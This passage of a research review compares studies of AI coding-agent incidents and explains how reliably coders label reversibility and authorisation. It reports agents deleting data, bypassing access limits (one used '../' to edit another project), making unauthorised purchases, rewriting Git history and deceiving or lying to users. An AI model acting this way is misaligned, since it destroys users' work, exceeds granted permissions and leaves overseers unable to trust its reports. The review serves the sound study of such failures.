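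The agent's reaction has the most missing data and is unknown in 55 of the 207 cases. Users may be more likely to quote an agent that apologised or lied than one that carried on. If so, the true share of agents that carried on unaware is higher than 68%.

#### What "40% unrecoverable" means

The user could not fully undo the harm in about 72 (40%) of the 180 cases with known recoverability. Including the 27 unknown cases would not change this share much. It would be 35% of all 207 cases if all 27 were recoverable and 48% if none were.

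It is harder to tell what the field measures, because the earlier version of the paper calls it "reversibility" and the later one calls it "recovery", with the same percentages. The examples mostly describe what recovery was possible. For instance, a case counts as easy if a Git command could bring the files back, and as partial loss if some of the work had never been saved in Git. The percentages therefore don't show how many people got their files back.

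They also include the 49 exploits. A researcher who shows that an agent can leak a password may have used a dummy password and lost nothing. Zhong and colleagues are right that nobody can "unread" a leaked credential, but its owner can usually replace it. Replacing it would count as compensation, which is not one of the field's possible values.

Recovery was often difficult partly because the harnesses' own undo features covered too little. According to the earlier version of the paper, shell commands caused 65% of the damage. At the time, Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot could roll back only changes made with their built-in tools, and Codex had no rollback. Users of these four had to rely on their own backups and version history when a shell command went wrong. Gemini CLI and OpenCode kept a separate Git history for rollback.

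### 547 failures of coding tools

Al Hasan and Biswas collected GitHub issues about a wider range of problems, including crashes, leaked secrets and false reports as well as lost files. They arrived at their sample in three steps:

1. They extracted 16,586 issues from the repositories of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code and Code Llama.
2. Three language models voted on whether each issue described a safety failure, which left 789.
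3. The lead author and two other annotators read those and confirmed 547. They removed setup errors, feature requests presented as safety concerns, and bugs with no effect on operations.

The confirmed failures make up 3.3% of the issues, but this is not the chance that an agent will fail, because that share depends on what else people post in those repositories. The filter also favoured precision over completeness, so it probably missed real failures that users had described poorly.

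Al Hasan and Biswas had planned to include six agent frameworks, or harnesses, but dropped them because most of the issues concerned things like interface bugs and local setup problems. This may have removed some mishaps that the harness caused. Zhong and colleagues found that harness failures contributed to 218 of their 290 reports, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas attributed only six of a sample of 15 incidents to the harness.

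Their 33 risk types fall into seven dimensions: system safety, security and privacy, functional integrity, trust and transparency, maintainability, behavioural alignment, and a group that includes biased code and copyright violations. These were the most common types:

| Risk type | Issues | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Violating a constraint or instruction | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destructive operations | 134 | 24.5% |
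| Authorisation bypass | 100 | 18.3% |
| Forgetting context | 89 | 16.3% |
| Deception | 86 | 15.7% |

The labels overlap, so the shares can't be added together. Al Hasan and Biswas reviewed 185 research papers alongside the issues, and none of the papers covered destructive operations or authorisation bypass. Research on coding models had concentrated on problems such as invented software packages and copied training data.

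#### Destructive operations and authorisation bypass

Al Hasan and Biswas coded consequences separately and found that users lost data in 170 incidents, compared with the 134 labeled "destructive operations". At least 36 of the data-loss incidents therefore lacked that label, presumably because the agent had corrupted or overwritten data instead of deleting it. A researcher who searched only for destructive operations would miss them.

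"Authorisation bypass" is harder to interpret. Al Hasan and Biswas define it as getting around access controls, lists of forbidden actions or other limits on permission. For example, one agent used `../`, which means the folder above, to leave its assigned folder and edit another project's source code. But their discussion of the results also includes agents that ran commands without the user verifying them. An agent may do that because nothing required it to ask, in which case there was no control to bypass. The 100 issues may therefore include both bypassed controls and missing approval steps, which need different remedies.

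#### Consequences and tasks

The most common consequence was system degradation (411 incidents), followed by data loss (170), security breaches (101) and financial loss (48). Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the financial losses mainly to agents setting up oversized infrastructure. But they gave that label to only two issues, one of them the Azure database, so most of the 48 must have had another cause.

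Bug fixing and setup or configuration together account for over 65% of the incidents. The figures for destructive operations are 77 during bug fixing and 65 during setup, a total of 142, but the whole sample has only 134 issues. Either some issues were counted under both tasks, or the task figures are counts of something other than issues.

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the risk of catastrophic failure grows with an agent's freedom to change things. This is plausible, since an agent that can only read files can't delete them. But developers may also ask agents to fix bugs far more often than to write documentation, which would affect the number of incidents recorded for each task. They acknowledge that the task figures are not "comparative risk estimates".

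The severity of incidents within each task is somewhat better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how common the task is. About 65% of the bug-fixing incidents and 68% of the setup incidents were of high or critical severity. The share was below half for optimisation and documentation, but the optimisation figure is based on only 18 failures.

### Severity mixed with irreversibility

Al Hasan and Biswas scored each incident from 1 to 5 and rated 326 of the 547 as high or critical:

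| Score | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5, critical | Immediate, irreversible harm | 150 |
| 4, high | Severe but recoverable, with extensive manual work | 176 |
| 3, medium | Silent degradation | 221 for scores 1 to 3 together |
| 2, low | Code that is harder to maintain | |
| 1, negligible | Trivial problems of style | |

This scale can't show whether severe incidents are harder to undo than minor ones, because it defines severity partly by reversibility. A score of 5 means irreversible and a score of 4 means recoverable. PocketOS would have scored 5 according to Crane's first post and 4 after Railway restored the data, although the agent's actions were the same.

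Al Hasan and Biswas illustrate the top score with two cases, neither of which is clearly irreversible. The first is the $2,400 Azure bill, and they do not report whether the developer asked Microsoft for a refund.

The second case is the eight-hour session in which an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code. The counts of deleted and added lines look like the totals Git gives when it compares two versions of a project. If the developer got them there, the older version still existed and the code was probably easy to restore. Any code that had never been saved in Git may be gone. Reversibility is best coded as "unknown" for both cases, so the 150 critical incidents may not all be permanent losses.

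Zhong and colleagues, by contrast, coded recovery as its own field but didn't score the reports for severity. They also published the results for each field separately, so their percentages don't show, for example, whether harm outside the project folder was harder to undo than harm inside it.

A better test would measure the size of a loss, such as the number of files, the amount of money or the hours of downtime, separately from whether it could be reversed. Deleting a scratch file that has no backup is irreversible but trivial, while the PocketOS deletion was large and reversible. Al Hasan and Biswas have published their annotated incidents, so another team could add a recovery field to the 170 cases of data loss without collecting new ones. Many of the values would probably be "unknown", because people who file complaints don't always report how the incident ended.

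### 20,574 recorded sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed ordinary work rather than complaints, using 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. About 14,800 came from developers who had saved their conversations with an agent using a tool called SpecStory and put the files on GitHub. The other 5,800 or so came from developers who had agreed to public logging.

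A language model searched each session for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. A second pass discarded nearly half of the 29,896 candidates because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118.

In 90.5% of these episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Agents damaged the system in 1,372 episodes, of which Tang and colleagues classified 1,361 as easy to reverse and 11 as hard. In those 11, agents did things like publishing a release without confirmation, or rewriting a project's Git history and deleting unsaved work.

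Most of the damage (76%) affected the code or the current task. Of the 11 hard cases, however, five affected something outside the project and four affected the state of the whole project, including its branches and deployments. This fits the idea that effects are harder to undo once they leave the developer's own files, but 11 cases are too few to establish it.

About 39% of the damage done by agents run from a command line affected the project's state or something outside it, compared with 14% for agents built into code editors. Tang and colleagues think this is because command-line agents deploy and publish more. The two groups also contained different agents doing different tasks, so the interface may not be the cause.

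#### Who made the repair

The sessions also provide some evidence about how much effort repairs took. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 1,504 episodes, or 9.3%. In 91.5% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3%.

The low figure for self-correction is partly a result of the method. An episode entered the sample only if the developer had corrected the agent or objected, so mistakes that an agent noticed and fixed itself would usually not appear. The figures also don't measure how long a repair took, because a one-line objection and an afternoon of argument would both count as an objection.

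Mittal and colleagues' categories for Reddit posts can't supply a comparable count of deletions or repairs.

### Why the recovery figures differ so much

| | Public reports of file misuse | GitHub issues about coding tools | Recorded sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 207 incidents and exploits | 547 issues | 16,118 episodes |
| How a case got in | Somebody reported it publicly | Somebody filed an issue | The developer objected during the session |
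| Recovery | A separate field | Part of the severity score | Easy or hard to reverse; who fixed it |
| Hard or impossible to undo | 40% of 180 known cases | Can't be separated from severity | 11 of 1,372 cases of damage (0.8%) |

The figures of 40% and 0.8% measure different things. Zhong and colleagues counted cases in which something remained lost, and put cases that took substantial effort to undo in a separate group. With both groups included, the share that was at least hard to undo would be 69%, which widens the gap.

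Selection probably explains much of it, since people rarely report mishaps that ended well. Al Hasan and Biswas likewise note that GitHub issues lean towards severe and visible failures. The 40% is therefore likely too high for agent mishaps in general.

The 0.8% may well be too low. Tang and colleagues could see only what happened in the conversation, so they would have missed damage discovered after it ended. SpecStory also keeps its logs inside the project, so an agent that wiped the whole project might have deleted the evidence too. Developers may also be less willing to publish a session that went disastrously wrong.

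The language model's labels are another weakness. In a test on 100 episodes, its severity labels matched the experts' only 64% of the time. If 1% of the episodes it labeled easy to reverse were actually hard to reverse, the number of hard-to-reverse episodes would rise from 11 to about 25.

### Shares of reports and rates of use

None of the percentages from the public reports is a rate per use. To estimate how often an agent deletes something by mistake, a researcher would need to know how many tasks agents completed without trouble, and neither collection of reports includes that number. There are 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about Copilot, but this doesn't show that Claude Code is more dangerous, because it may have had more users at the time, or users more inclined to file issues.

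Trends have the same problem. Al Hasan and Biswas counted 47 failure labels for June 2025, 100 for July and 182 for August. Tang and colleagues found that episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. These findings are compatible, because agents can fail less often per message while the number of people using them grows quickly.

The recorded sessions include ones in which nothing went wrong, so they can be used to estimate a rough rate. There were 11 hard-to-reverse cases in 20,574 sessions, or about one in 1,900. This rate applies only to developers who publish their logs, and all the doubts about the count of 11 apply to it too. A company can still compare it with its own records, which it cannot do with the 40% figure.

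The two collections of reports may also share some incidents, because both draw heavily on GitHub, include Claude Code, and cover overlapping dates. Adding 290 and 547 would count those incidents twice. Agreement between the collections, for example on how common deletions are, is also weaker confirmation than it would be if the reports came from different places.

The clearest gap in the three samples is that they consist almost entirely of coding tools. None of them could have included Operator's unauthorized purchase of eggs for Geoffrey Fowler, because Operator was shopping, not working on code or files. The lack of purchases in the results is therefore no evidence that agents rarely buy things without permission. The samples also underrepresent private company projects, where an agent may have access to far more valuable data.

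## Do coders agree on these fields?

The percentages from these studies are useful only if another coder, reading the same reports, would enter mostly the same values. Researchers can test this by having two people code the same incidents independently. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of incidents on which both chose the same value. But raw agreement can be high even when coders rarely agree on the cases that matter most.

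### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two coders judge whether the damage in 100 incidents was reversible:

| | Coder B: reversible | Coder B: irreversible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: reversible | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Coder A: irreversible | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Raw agreement is 85%. But both coders choose "reversible" most of the time, so they would often match even if neither had read the reports. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of what influences the response to cybersecurity incidents, gives the formula:

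κ = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. Coder A chooses "reversible" for 90% of incidents and coder B for 85%, so by chance both would choose it for 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5%. Both would choose "irreversible" for 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%. Pe is therefore 0.78, and

κ = (0.85 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78) = 0.07 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On a common scale by Landis and Koch, 0.32 is "fair", below "moderate" and "substantial".

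Kappa is low here because irreversible incidents are rare. The coders agreed on only five of the 20 incidents that at least one of them called irreversible. A count of permanent losses would be 10 using coder A's labels and 15 using coder B's.

If the coders had instead agreed on 45 reversible and 40 irreversible incidents, with the same 10 and 5 disagreements as before, raw agreement would still be 85% but kappa would be 0.70. Kappa therefore depends on how common each value is as well as how well the coders agree. Researchers should publish the full table of counts, because a reader can't tell from kappa alone which value the coders had trouble agreeing on.

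### Ordered values and several coders

Ordinary kappa counts all disagreements equally. This suits the operation field, where "send" is no closer to "pay" than to "delete". But it is too strict for an ordered scale such as Waghmare and Sufi's, which runs from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible), because confusing neighbouring classes is a smaller mistake than confusing R0 with R4.

Weighted kappa accounts for how far apart the two coders' classes are. With the simplest weights, a difference of one class on this scale counts as a quarter of a full disagreement. "Unknown" has no place in the order, so researchers should calculate weighted kappa only for incidents where both coders chose a class, and report the unknowns separately.

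Krippendorff's alpha (α) is more flexible because it works with any number of coders, even if some skipped some incidents, and with different kinds of values. *Beyond Description* (2025), a test of how well AI models understand actions, used alpha for three annotators, treating multiple-choice answers as unordered and scores from 0 to 10 as numbers. Alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the 100 incidents above, it is also about 0.32.

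Researchers interpret the same alpha differently. *Beyond Description* calls any value above 0.67 high agreement. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, follow Krippendorff's stricter convention, under which values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions. The stricter reading is safer for a field such as reversibility, where a few changed coded values can greatly alter the number of permanent losses.

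### What the agent studies checked

Al Hasan and Biswas report the highest agreement among the agent studies. Two annotators learned the initial taxonomy by jointly coding 100 GitHub issues. They then independently coded sets of 30 and 39 issues, and their labels agreed with the first author's at kappas of 0.93 and 1.00.

The paper does not specify which fields these figures cover. They probably cover the types of risk, such as "destructive operations", because the annotators had trained on that taxonomy. Nothing in the description suggests that they also cover severity, so they aren't evidence that the count of 150 critical incidents is reliable. Ordinary kappa requires one value per item, but an issue could have several risk types, and the paper doesn't explain how agreement was calculated for those issues.

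The taxonomy also changed after the test. The annotators kept looking for new kinds of failure, and the team later merged related codes, for example combining infinite loops and memory leaks into "resource exhaustion". Some types were also too rare to test in such small sets. Only two of the 547 issues involved oversized infrastructure, so a set of 39 would probably contain none. The high kappas show that people trained on the taxonomy could reproduce the first author's labels, but someone with only the final codebook might do worse.

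Zhong and colleagues give no agreement figure, either for the 100 reports they labelled by hand or for the agent's labels that they reviewed. The finding that 40% of the damage was not fully recoverable therefore has no published measure of reliability. Reviewing an agent's labels can catch obvious errors, but a reviewer who sees a proposed label may accept it even if they would have chosen a different one. The number of reports attributed at least partly to the harness fell from 226 of 290 in the earlier version of the paper to 218 in the later one, presumably because the team had refined its definitions.

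Waghmare and Sufi reviewed the reversibility classes of 150 tools, which they selected so that every class was well represented. Sufi rated 148 and left two undecided for lack of evidence. Of the 148 ratings, 75 (51%) matched the draft labels, 67 were higher and six were lower.

This did not test independent agreement, because Sufi is a coauthor, saw the AI's suggestions, and approved 139 of the ratings in batches. Waghmare and Sufi therefore report no kappa or alpha, and they acknowledge that they did not run the three-person experiment they had planned.

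The differences are still informative because they were so one-sided. Careless mistakes would probably have gone in both directions, so the reviewer or the AI seems to have applied a stricter standard. In the sample, 31 tools had the draft label R1 (the user can restore the earlier state exactly), but only two of the 148 ratings were R1. Almost every draft claim of exact restoration was therefore open to question.

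### Agreement in other AI studies

Jiao and colleagues did measure independent agreement. They coded 1,331 incidents involving children, such as fake sexual images and harmful chatbot conversations. Before discussing their answers, two coders compared a random sample of 150:

| Field | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Type of harm | α = 0.73 |
| Failure that led to the harm | α = 0.67 |
| Whether to flag a plausible worst case | κ = 0.58 |

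Agreement was lower for the fields that required more inference. The coders had particular trouble separating improper use from malicious use, a distinction that can depend on what the user meant to do. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat all their findings about failures as provisional. By analogy, coders of agent incidents will probably agree more about what an agent deleted than about whether anyone could have restored it.

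Average agreement can also be high when agreement on one category is low. In *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022), which coded entries from the AI Incident Database, alpha averaged 0.94 but was only 0.43 for AI used in recruitment. One coder had put automated dismissals under recruitment and the other under the supervision of employees. A one-sentence rule on where to put dismissals could have prevented this disagreement.

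Very high agreement figures often come from small samples. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) sorts failures in the measurement of AI systems into six classes. An outside engineer who had seen only the class definitions and incident descriptions agreed with the author on all 20 incidents, for a kappa of 1.00. This is a better design than training the coders together, but two coders who disagree on one incident in ten would still agree on all 20 about 12% of the time.

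*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) shows the uncertainty more clearly, reporting a kappa of 0.89 for the causes of 31 service incidents with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.00. Even with 100 incidents, the interval for the kappa of 0.32 calculated above would be about 0.06 to 0.58. The results from Al Hasan and Biswas's sets of 30 and 39 issues deserve similar caution.

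#### Authorisation

The closest comparison for the authorisation field is *DelegationBench* (2026), in which three annotators read 156 scenarios and decided whether an agent should act, ask, make a request or refuse. Each pair of annotators agreed on 63% to 69% of the scenarios, with kappas from 0.41 to 0.48. Alpha for all three was 0.44, and it rose to 0.54 when the only question was whether the agent should act.

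The annotators' confidence was a poor predictor of their agreement. One annotator gave the highest confidence rating to 155 of the 156 answers, but agreed with the other two only slightly more often than those two agreed with each other.

Coding a past incident is different because the coder can often quote the user's instruction. But the coder knows that the action turned out badly, which may make it seem more clearly forbidden than it was. If coders cannot reliably distinguish "not covered" from "forbidden", researchers can combine the two when counting incidents and keep the quoted instruction for anyone who needs the distinction.

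#### Models as coders

*BenchTrace* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash label failures in agents' work on six tasks. Their agreement on the type of failure, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.23 to 0.64. These figures may overstate their agreement, because both models received the same draft labels and the comparison included only failures that both had found. Agreement was especially low on two tasks with more complex lists of failure types, which is another reason to keep lists of values short.

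In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three people tagged five AI security incidents. On average, the coders shared 71% of all the tags they used. ChatGPT and the human coders shared only about 55%. Newer models may do better, but a research team would have to test that with its own codebook.

*Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), which presents a method for labelling what agents do in recorded sessions, reports agreement of 0.982 between two isolated runs. This shows that the method is repeatable, but not that two people coding independently would choose the same labels, because a model can make the same mistake in both runs.

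### Why coders disagree, and rules that would help

Waghmare and Sufi trace many of the differences in their review to unstated assumptions. Coders of incidents would face similar questions, and a codebook could answer them in advance:

| Cause of disagreement | Written rule |
|---|---|
| What counts as the effect | Name the files, records, money or access that changed, and judge only whether those could return to their earlier state. Put any other effect in its own row. |
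| Who must be able to undo it | Enter "restorable" if anyone could have restored it with the means available at the time. Name that person or company in a separate field. |
| Whether observers count | Ignore them when coding a loss or a change. Put a disclosure in its own row, and enter "irreversible" if someone unauthorised saw the information or "unknown" if the sources don't say. |
| Missing facts | Enter a value only if a source supports it, and quote the source. Otherwise, enter "unknown". |

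The rule about effects matters even for simple actions. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a database table with automatic numbering. Deleting the table left behind an empty internal table that the database had used to keep count. Coders might disagree about whether the original state had been restored. Under the written rule, they would all enter "restorable", because the user's own records had returned to their earlier state. The rule ignores some harmless traces, but coders record what they judged in the row, so a reader with stricter standards can still disagree.

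The reviewer and the draft labels also differed on whether a class should allow for possible failures. That question matters when someone is deciding what to let an agent do, but in an incident record the coder should enter only what happened.

The second rule settles cases such as PocketOS, where the customer could not restore the data but the hosting provider could.

The disclosure at Meta should be coded "unknown" under the rule about observers, because Oso's account does not establish whether any unauthorised engineer looked at the exposed data.

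The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy offers an alternative to the strict rule about missing facts. It separates what annotators know from what they consider potential or likely, as Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. Recording guesses makes sense for technical causes, which news reports rarely explain, because an expert's guess may be the only information available. It is riskier for reversibility, where even a provider's documentation can be misleading, as Railway's was. Coders could put such guesses in a note, where nobody would count them as findings.

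#### Dividing an incident into rows

Two coders can't compare their values until they have divided the incident into the same rows. If one coder uses separate rows for the people Replit's agent invented and the records it deleted, and the other puts both in one row, some of the first coder's values will have nothing to be compared with.

Paeth and colleagues describe the same problem for whole incidents. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families. It is hard to tell when the harm began or ended, or whether each family's case should count as a separate incident.

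Researchers should therefore measure agreement on the number of rows before comparing the values in them. *Canonical Procedural Actions* similarly compared the number of actions found in its two runs, which matched in 340 of 354 messages, and then compared the labels.

### Unknown, not applicable and disputed

A blank field could mean that the coder found no answer, that the question made no sense for this incident, or that the sources contradicted one another. These situations need separate values:

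- Unknown: the question applies, but the sources don't answer it. An example is whether Cursor asked for approval before the PocketOS deletion.
- Not applicable: the question does not arise. A deletion that a safeguard stopped needs no recovery method, and a deleted file has no payee.
- Disputed: sources in a position to know give incompatible answers. The coder should record each answer and who gave it.

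Coders should not use "disputed" for every contradiction in the press. The articles that called PocketOS's data loss permanent were only repeating an outdated account. But the agent's involvement in the loss of the Swedish television season is disputed, because the broadcaster denied it.

The value also should not record disagreements between coders. If two coders read the same undisputed source differently, they should save their original answers, discuss them and agree on a final value. Without the original answers, nobody could calculate kappa or see which rule needs revising.

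How researchers treat "unknown" can greatly change the measured agreement. Suppose two coders both choose a reversibility class for 60 of 100 incidents and agree on 57 of them. For each of the other 40, one coder chooses a class and the other enters "unknown". Raw agreement is 95% if researchers drop those 40 incidents and 57% if they count "unknown" as a value. Researchers can treat unknowns as missing values when they calculate alpha, but this discards the coders' judgements that the evidence is insufficient, so they should report both figures.

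### Testing the fields

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of whether coders agree on a full set of fields for an agent's actions, permissions, reversibility and recovery. Waghmare and Sufi say that such a test of their classes would need several raters who can't see one another's answers, a fixed definition of the effect, enough source evidence, and ratings collected before any discussion. For incident records, all the coders should also receive the same articles, posts and statements. Otherwise, two coders may record different values only because one found Railway's statement and the other didn't.

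At least some coders should be people who did not write the codebook, since the people who wrote it know what they meant by an unclear rule. A sensible order would be to have them code a small pilot set, rewrite the rules that caused trouble, and then test the new rules on incidents they have not discussed.

The test also needs enough rare cases. If a tenth of incidents are irreversible, a random set of 30 will contain about three, which is too few to judge whether coders can recognise them. Researchers could include more, as Waghmare and Sufi did with the rarer classes of tools. The values in that set would be more evenly balanced than in the whole collection, so its kappa would not apply to the collection. Researchers would need a second, random set to estimate agreement in ordinary use.
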